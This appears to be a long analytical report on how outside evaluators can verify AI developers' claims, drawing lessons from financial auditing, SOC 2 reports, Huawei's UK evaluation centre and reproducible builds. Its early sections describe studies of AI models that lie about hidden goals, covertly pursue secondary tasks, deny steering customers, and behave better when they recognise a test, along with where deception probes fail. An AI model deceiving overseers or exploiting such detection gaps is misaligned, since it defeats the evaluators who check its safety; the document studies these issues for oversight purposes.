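Nearly all the benefit came from the single layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could reasonably cite this as a reason to share only that layer with an auditor who is testing for lies. But in the manipulation audit, the layer closest to the input helped too. The benefit also varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, where the text of the replies already revealed a good deal. A rule about access based on one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

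### New kinds of lie

The good results in lie detection came from testing probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on new kinds, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probes rated an honest reply as more likely to be a lie than an actual lie about one time in three. In one setting, where models chose wrong answers because the user seemed to intend harm, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

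More training data made these results slightly worse on average, and so did more access in the harmful-user setting. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were overfitting, or learning details specific to their training examples. A probe trained on models instructed to deceive, for example, may learn to recognise the instructions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier probes trained on simple pairs of contrasting examples. Those probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, but they were partly detecting conversations about deception rather than deception itself. An auditor with deep access but a narrow set of examples could therefore place unjustified confidence in its findings.

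More varied training examples seem to help probes a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, then tested them on AI agents that were secretly doing a second job alongside the one the user had asked for. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions.

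Detectors whose AUROCs differ by only 0.01 can still differ in ways that matter in practice. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent steps, their best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3. But the text monitors were not given the agents' written reasoning, so an evaluator who can read it might gain less from a probe.

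Access to activations is most valuable when an auditor can't settle a question from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two versions of a model that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts were essentially the same, but a probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

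Across eight models with planted goals, though, a less demanding method did about as well as the probe. The auditor asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Reading output probabilities requires only grey-box access, which a developer can provide with much less risk to its secrets than the access a probe needs.

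Another of their tests shows how an auditor with deep access can still miss a problem. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the model's instructions said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, so its denials were in a sense true, and the probe flagged only 2% of them. An auditor who tested only as a free user would have found nothing, even with access to the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that this currently limits ambitious audits before release.

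Even the probe that catches 94% of lies would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and an auditor runs the probe on a million replies. It would catch 940 of the 1,000 lies but also flag about 20,000 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in 22 would be a lie. That may be good enough for choosing transcripts for a person to read, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that a model lies.

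### When a model recognises the test

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that black-box tests for deception are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It draws on an experiment that Apollo ran on OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers edited o3's written reasoning to remove thoughts about being in a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made it look considerably better behaved than it was.

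If the developer shares a model's raw reasoning, the evaluator can read any thoughts about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model put its awareness into words 0.8% of the time. If those readings are right, someone with only the written reasoning would have missed most of the cases. Nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised, so the reliability of the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's tools.

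Apollo Research asks for access to the model's raw reasoning, activations and fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for "steerable" interfaces, which suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness so that it behaves as though the situation were real. Anthropic used this method on two of its models and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

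Apollo Research would benefit commercially from deeper access, and much of its evidence comes from developers examining their own models. An outsider with a few weeks might learn much less from activations than people who built the model and have had months to study it. The o3 experiment didn't need activations, only the power to edit the model's reasoning. Still, Apollo's most modest proposal is hard to argue with. If a developer used some form of access to reach its safety conclusions, an evaluator checking those conclusions should have equivalent access, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary. AuditBench's poor results for white-box tools don't really count against this, because its models had hidden behaviours but were not trying to work out whether they were being tested.

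### Who supplies the internals?

Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that would let auditors run white-box tools without being able to copy the weights. There are good security reasons for this, but an evaluator who receives activations through a developer's interface still relies on the developer to run the computation and send back the results.

Steering is the most exposed to error. If a developer's interface suppressed test awareness only weakly or not at all, the model would behave much as before, and the evaluator might conclude that awareness made no difference. The evaluator could guard against this by varying the steering strength and checking that the model mentioned being in a test less often.

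Goyal and colleagues point out that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to change one answer, but the auditor still needs a good enough probe and many samples to notice a fake. In their manipulation audit, the probe could find a mismatch because the simulated developer substituted another input and then supplied genuine internals for it. A developer that connected the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose, could supply genuine activations from that model in every layer. Those activations would all be consistent with one another, but the auditor's findings would be about a model that the developer did not plan to release.

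Fine-tuning is a little easier to check from outside. An evaluator could add a harmless habit to the training examples, such as ending every answer about geography with a particular word, and then test whether the model picked it up. If it did, some training must have taken place, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the developer had used all the examples or trained the right model.

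## How do financial auditors treat evidence the client produces?

Even an evaluator who sees a model's activations gets them from the developer. Financial auditors have depended on their clients in a similar way for much longer. They check a company's accounts mostly against the company's own ledgers, invoices and software, and the company pays them to do it. Investors use the results anyway, partly because detailed rules govern what an auditor may accept from a client and what happens when the client withholds something.

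The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes these rules for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the audit firms that follow them. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it.

### Testing the company's own records

The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Collecting more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. By the same logic, an AI evaluator who doubts that an API is running the right model gains little by sending it another 10,000 prompts.

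Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they obtain through someone else, and originals are better than copies. Auditors may also question the company's staff, but answers alone are never enough to support a conclusion about an important item in the accounts. OpenAI's replies to METR's checklist about GPT-5 were answers of this kind, though METR also had its own test results.

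Suppose an auditor wants to know how much customers owe, and the company's software prints a list of unpaid invoices. The auditor has to test either the list's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it, and decide whether the list is detailed enough to be useful. To test accuracy, the auditor can pick invoices from the list and look for the orders and deliveries behind them. This won't reveal missing invoices, so to test completeness the auditor has to start from another source, such as delivery records, and check that each delivery led to an invoice. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion ran a similar check when they drew messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

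Auditors often test company data poorly. In the PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspections, 17% of the deficiencies concerned weak testing of the data's accuracy and completeness, or of the controls over the data.

Software now lets auditors examine every transaction in an account instead of a sample, and the PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to reflect this. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2024), the amendments put more emphasis on controls over information technology and tell auditors how to evaluate electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then gave to the auditor. A customer's purchase order, for instance, comes from outside the company, but the company could have edited it before handing it over. The auditor must now find out where the file came from and how the company stored and processed it, then test either the file or the controls for signs of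 alteration.

This requirement applies to financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so many companies are now in their first year under it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) softened it somewhat by letting auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. This saves pointless work on low-risk files, but an auditor who trusts the client too much will also tend to think the possibility is remote.

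### Testing how the company works

At larger listed companies, auditors also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. One control might require a second manager to approve any payment above $100,000. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor first considers whether the control would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it.

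To test whether a manager approves payments properly, an auditor could ask the manager, watch an approval, inspect the signatures on past payments or repeat the manager's checks. The PCAOB lists these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest. It also warns that people may behave differently when an auditor is watching, and AI models that can recognise a test may do the same. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

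An auditor has to test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the control works. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer cites a lack of serious incidents as evidence that its safeguards work. The safeguards may be good, or nobody may have seriously tried to get past them yet.

In both fields, a system can also change after it is tested. An auditor who tests a control in September has to consider what might have changed by the end of the year. For a fully automated control, the auditor can rely on the earlier test after verifying that the program has not changed, provided that the company's controls over access and program changes still work. But even an unchanged program can give wrong answers if someone has edited the data it uses, such as a table of interest rates. An AI evaluator could likewise confirm that a model's weights are the same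 as before and still miss a new filter or hidden instruction. Financial auditors can examine the company's records of program changes, but AI evaluators rarely see such records.

### One bank balance, checked twice

Imagine a company reports $50 million in a bank account on December 31 but has only $12 million. The finance director has altered the company's records to hide the difference.

The auditor begins with the company's cash report, which shows $50 million. The figures add up and the total matches the ledger. The auditor asks for the bank statement, and the finance director sends a doctored PDF that shows the same amount. All three records now agree, but the finance director has had control of all of them.

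The auditor then writes to the bank, at an address found without the company's help. The form leaves the balance blank, so a busy bank employee can't just agree with the company's figure. The bank replies directly to the auditor that the balance is $12 million. Because the auditor also asked about other dealings with the company, the bank mentions a $20 million loan missing from the accounts. The auditor still has to investigate the $38 million gap. Payments in transit can cause innocent differences, but they are unlikely to explain one this large.

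| Evidence | If the company has $50 million | If it has $12 million and has altered its records |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cash report | $50 million | $50 million |
| Bank statement supplied by the company | $50 million | $50 million |
| Bank's reply to the auditor | $50 million | $12 million |

Accountants call the letter to the bank a confirmation request. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* replaced the old standard for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It requires auditors to confirm cash held by others in this way or to get the information directly from the bank's own records, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. The auditor must choose which accounts to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. A reply from an unexpected address may mean that someone has intercepted the request, and a reply by telephone alone counts as no reply. The auditor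 can use an electronic service to send requests and receive replies, but not if the company can override the service's controls.

These details reflect past failures. The Federal Register (2023) records that, in its inspections, the PCAOB had continued to find problems with confirmations, and that it had brought enforcement cases over problems such as auditors' failure to keep control of the confirmation process.

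### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020, a week after disclosing that its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. A trustee was supposedly holding the money at two banks in the Philippines. Documents in the banks' names appeared to confirm the balances, but the banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client.

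EY had accepted weak evidence about Wirecard's cash before. That month, the Financial Times reported that EY had gone more than three years without directly asking a bank in Singapore about accounts where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

Wirecard had arranged for a trustee to hold the money, and the trustee's documents took the place of an answer from the bank. Because trustees work for neither the company's finance department nor the auditor, an auditor who relies on such documents may believe that an outsider has confirmed the balance, even though the evidence came through someone the client chose.

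Asking the Singapore bank directly was a routine step that would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier. EY called the fraud elaborate, said it involved several parties around the world, and argued that even a very thorough audit might not uncover one like it. That is true of some frauds. If the bank's own staff had been part of the scheme, they could have sent EY a false reply. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks.

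### When the client says no

An auditor who can't get the evidence needed for an opinion faces a scope limitation. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* sets out the possible responses in an audit of financial statements. If the gap is important but contained, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of what the missing evidence would have shown. If the gap is too large for that, the auditor issues a disclaimer, formally stating that they have no opinion on the accounts.

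The auditor's response also depends on why evidence is missing. Records may have burned in a fire, or the auditor may have started too late to watch the company count its stock. But if the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The rule is stricter for audits of internal controls, where the auditor must disclaim or withdraw if the scope of the work is restricted at all. Even then, the auditor must report any serious weakness already found.

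The PCAOB also controls how auditors word their reports. The auditor must describe a limitation in the audit report, not just in a note to the company's accounts. The auditor can't use the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion because it isn't forceful enough. In a disclaimer, the auditor should not list the work done, since the list might distract readers from the lack of an opinion. For the same reason, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give one on a few individual figures.

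AI evaluators usually do something closer to the opposite, describing their access, tests and interviews at length alongside the limitations. This is more informative for specialists, who can judge what each test was worth. But a journalist or customer may remember that the testing took six weeks and forget its limitations.

Redactions like those METR reports in its reviews are mostly not scope limitations, because they restrict what readers see rather than what the evaluator saw. Financial auditors also publish very little of their evidence. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on how the company divides its computing power is closer to a scope limitation. A financial auditor in that position would ask whether the opinion depended on the missing work. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research probably did not depend on it, but a conclusion about whether Anthropic gives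 safety enough resources would have.

### Lying to the auditor

A company that withholds evidence gets a worse audit opinion, but misleading an auditor can break the law. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) bans a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing its auditor if they knew or should have known that doing so could make the accounts materially misleading. The ban covers failed attempts, and a misleading statement can violate it without proof of intent to defraud.

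The ban also covers anyone acting under the direction of an officer or director, even someone they do not supervise. A customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at the company's request can break the rule. The SEC's examples of improper influence include bribes, misleading legal analyses, threats to cancel the audit and attempts to remove a partner who objects to the company's accounting. An offer of future employment can also count if it is used to sway the auditor.

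Some commenters on the draft rule wanted it to cover less dramatic tactics, such as putting auditors under undue time pressure or giving them information late. The SEC agreed that these could break the rule in some circumstances. When AI developers set conditions for evaluators that favour the developer, the conditions are often of this kind. A one-week test window would not break such a rule by itself, since a company may have ordinary reasons for a tight schedule. It could do so if an email showed that an executive chose the week so that the evaluator would miss something.

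### Who inspects the auditors?

The PCAOB inspects audit firms because auditors may not follow even good rules. It inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies and other issuers of securities, and most others at least every three years. In 2024 its staff inspected over 230 firms and reviewed more than 900 audits, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to review, partly at random and partly by risk, and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* states that the audit firm cannot limit or influence the selection. The inspectors read the firm's working papers and interview its staff. They have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they can judge whether the firm gathered enough evidence but often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. Their criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the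 firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Recent results for the "Big Four" firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have raised doubts about the inspections themselves. Inspectors found that the auditor had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% over the same period. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 was due to chance.

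The firms may have become better at auditing, and their results had already been improving. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. In what it acknowledges is speculation, the post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the public sees only the final report, not what the inspectors originally wrote.

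The PCAOB may also rely more on the firms it inspects. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and risky areas of the accounts. He said this could let them inspect more audits. It could also steer them away from problems the firm has missed or would rather not disclose, unless they continue to choose some audits at random.

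Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would give AI evaluators a reason to worry about someone other than the developer. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that it would also need protection from politicians and from the firms it inspects.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluters

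In financial auditing, the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

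The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. Under this system, the regulator's side randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements as "back-checks". In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

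Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

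Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings. But the reforms were introduced together, so the experiment shows little about how well random assignment or central payment would have worked without the back-checks.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but it covers only part of the problem in AI. Gujarat's auditors could take a sample from the chimney themselves, and many then chose to report a false number. An honest AI evaluator may still get the wrong number, because the developer runs the equipment. A central fund would not change that, so the nearest equivalent of Gujarat's reform would also stop the developer from choosing the evaluator and deciding whether to give it access.

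Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can test frontier models and most of them specialise. A biosecurity group can't easily stand in for a team that studies scheming. Back-checks look more practical. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests, as long as the developer didn't know in advance which ones. This would catch careless or overly friendly evaluators, but not a developer that gave both teams the same altered model.

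### Which rules would work for AI?

AI evaluators could follow several of the accountants' rules with only discipline and some cooperation from the developer. Other rules depend on institutions or records that mostly don't exist for AI.

| Rule in financial auditing | Use in AI evaluation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test completeness from a separate set of records | Compare the logs supplied with another trace of the same activity | The developer usually holds both |
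| Don't rely on staff answers alone | Ask for the document or data behind each answer | Confidentiality |
| Check for changes since the last test | Repeat some tests on the released model | Evaluators often can't see the settings on the server |
| Vary tests unpredictably | Change the tasks and dates without warning | Developers often agree the plan in advance |
| Confirm directly with an outsider | Ask a cloud provider, customer or victim of an incident | For many facts, no outsider has a record |
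| Disclaim when the client restricts the work | Publish a statement that no conclusion is possible | No agreed form, and little cost to the developer |

Confirmation is the most valuable rule on this list and probably the hardest to copy in AI audits. A bank keeps its own record of a client's balance because it owes the client the money, so it has a strong reason to get the figure right. No outsider keeps a similar record of how a developer trained a model, the results of its internal tests or how often its agents misbehaved last month.

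Outsiders do sometimes hold relevant records. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack by OpenAI's agents, and the German wiki kept a public history of the agents' edits. A cloud company could confirm how much computing power a developer had rented, though not what the developer did with it. Evaluators should probably look for such records more often. As the Wirecard case shows, they should also contact the outsider themselves rather than accept a letter passed on by the developer.

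AI evaluators also have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. Financial auditors make hard judgements too, but they can compare the accounts with a common set of accounting principles, and they share an idea of which errors are large enough to matter. Nobody has set how many failed attempts, or how much elicitation, should support a statement that a model can't break into a network. Without such a standard, it is hard for evaluators to call a restriction on their work a scope limitation, because the developer can always reply that the remaining evidence was sufficient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state a level of assurance with their findings, so that readers would at least know how much the auditor took on trust.

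A standard disclaimer would be easier to create. Evaluators could agree on a short statement to place before any account of their work when a developer's restrictions prevent a conclusion. METR came close to this when it warned the public not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, but METR chose the wording itself, and another evaluator might express the same doubt more gently or leave it out.

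The consequences of a disclaimer would matter more than its wording. A listed American company has to file audited accounts, and a disclaimer does not satisfy that requirement, so a company that denies its auditor access soon has a serious problem with regulators and investors. An AI developer that received a disclaimer from an evaluator it had invited could generally release the model anyway, and might choose a different evaluator next time.

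## How do security auditors check software they do not control?

Computer security auditors are closer to AI evaluators in their position, since they examine software that someone else owns and can change once the audit ends. They use several kinds of checks, each of which requires them to take something on trust.

In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its systems. The two sides first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, on which dates and by what methods. A bank might let testers attack its website but forbid them to touch the payment system or trick staff over the telephone. The agreement also protects the testers, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. Real attackers ignore these limits, so a clean result means only that these testers failed to get into these systems in the time they had. Testers often work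 on a copy of the system to avoid disrupting customers, and they usually take the company's word that the copy matches the original.

In a source-code review, the auditor reads the program as its engineers wrote it. This can reveal flaws that an outside attacker might take years to find, such as a password left in the code. But the reviewer has to assume that the code is complete and that the company runs it. Open designs make this easier to check. Cure53's *Pentest Report CrypTech* covers a 2018 review of the code and cryptography in a device that protects encryption keys. CrypTech publishes the hardware specifications and the code, so a buyer who doubts that a finished device runs the reviewed code can build one, which few commercial products allow.

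Source-code review works for only part of an AI system. A reviewer can read the filters, monitors and server programs around a model, since these are ordinary software, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and tell what it will do.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Most companies that buy online services don't run either kind of check. They ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls and, if the supplier chooses, on matters such as privacy. The supplier's managers write a description of the system and sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The auditor tests what they describe, so the managers have much influence over what the audit covers.

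A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose a company promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day. For Type I, the auditor checks that the company has a suitable procedure. For Type II, the auditor also samples employees who left during the period and checks when each lost access. If the company missed the deadline for one in ten departing employees, a random sample of 25 would include at least one late case about 93% of the time.

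A supplier that rents its servers from a cloud company can leave the cloud company's controls out of its audit report. The supplier must say that it has done so and state which controls it assumes the cloud company has. Readers who care about those controls need the cloud company's own report.

The most serious recent accusations about SOC 2 reports concern Delve, a start-up that sold software for getting through such audits. In March 2026, the anonymous source DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors then approved without scrutiny. *The Delve Scandal*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, traces the accusation to a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports, whose conclusions had allegedly been written in advance. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then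 called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain identical descriptions and even a repeated typo, but they would be a poor explanation for test results filled in before any testing. However, the leaked reports were drafts, and an auditor may have meant to correct them. The auditors' working papers should show whether anyone did the tests, but customers don't normally see those papers.

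IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. If the allegations about Delve are true, one company controlled the evidence, the conclusions and the choice of auditor. An AI evaluator who accepts a developer's logs, test software and suggested wording gives up some of the same protections, even if everyone involved is honest.

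### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, became prominent in Britain in 2004 after winning work on a major upgrade of BT's network. The government wanted assurance that Huawei's equipment did not threaten national security. Under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

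According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff. But the staff had to pass the same vetting as members of the intelligence services, and their primary obligation was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

Engadget's *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015) reports that a parliamentary committee worried in 2013 that the arrangement relied on self-policing. The government set up the oversight board the following year, chaired by a GCHQ director with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government, Huawei and the telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's managers, and the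 government paid EY for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

When the centre found a flaw, it told its owner, Huawei, at the same time as the affected telephone companies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. In rare cases it told Huawei later, so that Britain could protect its networks first. An AI evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement can often report flaws only to the developer.

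### Was it the same code?

Engineers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs, which is very hard for people to read. The centre reviewed source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* warns that Huawei could give reviewers a clean version and install another with a backdoor.

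The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and couldn't. In its *Annual Report 2016*, the board still called this "a very challenging requirement", though it thought the early work showed promise. A basic obstacle turned out to be that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei sent all the code again in 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one.

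The centre's reviewers were independent enough, but in 2015 and 2016 they were working from incomplete code. Huawei's staff may have thought they were sending everything relevant. EY found no major concerns about the centre's independence in either year, and the board advised the government that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated".

The board repeated its favourable verdict in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), although that year's full report disclosed the missing code. The report also disclosed that Huawei could not get consistent binaries when it built a product twice from the same source. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have missed a serious reason to doubt it.

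In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board lowered its verdict to "limited assurance". Huawei and the centre had worked on four products from different product groups and got one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on software versions the operators could not use.

The *Annual Report 2019* explains why the work was so hard. The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools could produce different output from the same input, and components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. Even so, Huawei's disorderly build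 process made it impossible to show that the reviewed code was the code in use, and a saboteur could have exploited that gap.

By the time of the *annual report 2020*, the centre had matched eight builds. The board welcomed this progress but noted that each match was still a "bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, and the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. The centre also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station across four operators. Huawei said all five came from a global product line but gave no evidence that the NCSC accepted, so the centre couldn't rely on reviews done in other countries.

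In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board reported that work on matching builds was on schedule but that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall. It also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. After ten years of government supervision, Huawei still had some influence over what was examined.

The NCSC had called the centre's effective operation "a fundamental component" of its arrangements with Huawei. But in 2020 it advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it feared that new American sanctions would prevent it from providing enough assurance about them. Huawei was replacing American components with others, which the centre would have had to analyse from scratch. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government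 has since closed the board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

The centre mostly failed to show that the code it reviewed was the code running in the networks, but it was good at finding flaws. In 2018, with about 38 staff, it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, unanimously agreed its critical reports of 2018 and 2019 and published its full analysis without a confidential annex. Huawei had a strong reason to tolerate the criticism because it wanted to keep selling to British operators.

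### Building the same program twice

The centre wanted a somewhat looser version of what programmers call a reproducible build. The standard method works like this:

1. The developer releases the source code with an exact record of the compiler, libraries and settings.
2. Two or more people who do not depend on each other compile the source on their own machines.
3. Each of them calculates a cryptographic hash of the resulting file. This is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
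4. They compare their hashes with each other and with the hash of the developer's file. Ideally, someone copies that file from a machine in use rather than accepting one from the developer.

Matching hashes are very good evidence that the file came from that source code. A corrupted compiler could still insert the same backdoor into everyone's copy. A match also doesn't show that the code is any good, as the board pointed out in 2019.

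A mismatch is harder to interpret. Some compilers write the build time into the file, so two honest engineers who start a minute apart get different hashes. Making a build reproducible largely means finding and removing such differences. Huawei and the centre accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical, so someone had to explain the remaining differences.

### A model in someone else's data centre

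A telephone company can copy Huawei's binary from equipment in its own network, but a customer of a closed AI model receives only the model's answers and can't hash the model file, which stays on the developer's servers.

A model also has no source code in the same sense. The closest equivalent is its training data and the program that trained it. To "compile" the model again, an auditor would have to repeat the training, which would be enormously expensive and would probably still produce slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so changing the order of the calculations can slightly change the results, and these differences can grow over a long training run. An auditor checking whether someone had tampered with the training might want to repeat a small part of it. But most evaluators test the finished model, so they mainly need to know whether it is the one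 that customers get.

The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be to hash everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the sampling settings and the rules that send some requests to another model. The developer would record these hashes when testing began, and someone would recalculate them later on the live servers. If the developer did this alone, the evaluator would have to trust the developer's report of the hashes. An embedded evaluator could choose a server without warning and watch the calculation, although someone would still have to show that the server was answering customers. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs are attempts to make this check possible without an observer.

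Models with identical hashes could still give different answers to the same prompt. Models usually generate text partly at random, and the way a busy server groups requests can change the result even when the developer has turned that randomness off. But if the hashes matched, an evaluator who got a different answer would have reason to think chance was a more likely explanation than a secret change of model.

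### What would survive a changing model?

A written scope is useful for AI audits, but a product name is too vague to define one. The agreement should identify the exact version, the filters and the tools the model can use. Because the model's answers vary, the agreement should also fix the number of attempts and define a dangerous result before anyone sees the scores. The two sides could list the changes that would make the conclusion out of date, such as new weights or permission to run commands. Developers will reasonably resist a list that makes every small update trigger a new audit.

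Evaluators could start listing exclusions immediately. EY's audits of the centre regularly excluded the technical quality of its work and whether the arrangement was appropriate. An AI evaluator could similarly state that it did not test the versions used inside the company, or those that customers reach through other cloud providers. Such a list remains true when the model changes. But evaluators can list only the gaps they know about. In 2015 the centre did not know that it was missing code, so it could hardly have warned anyone.

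Testing over a period, as in a Type II report, suits a developer's procedures better than it suits a model, because the model may change several times during the period while the procedures should stay in place. An auditor could pick model updates at random from a six-month period and check whether the developer ran its required safety tests before each one. The auditor could also sample alerts from the same period and check how quickly staff responded.

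Measuring the behaviour of each version takes much more work. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of test conversations, and an update doubles this to 4%. An evaluator needs about 1,140 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Running that many tests is practical for short exchanges, but not for tasks that take a model many hours. Evaluators will probably have to repeat a few important tests after every update and save the full set for major releases.

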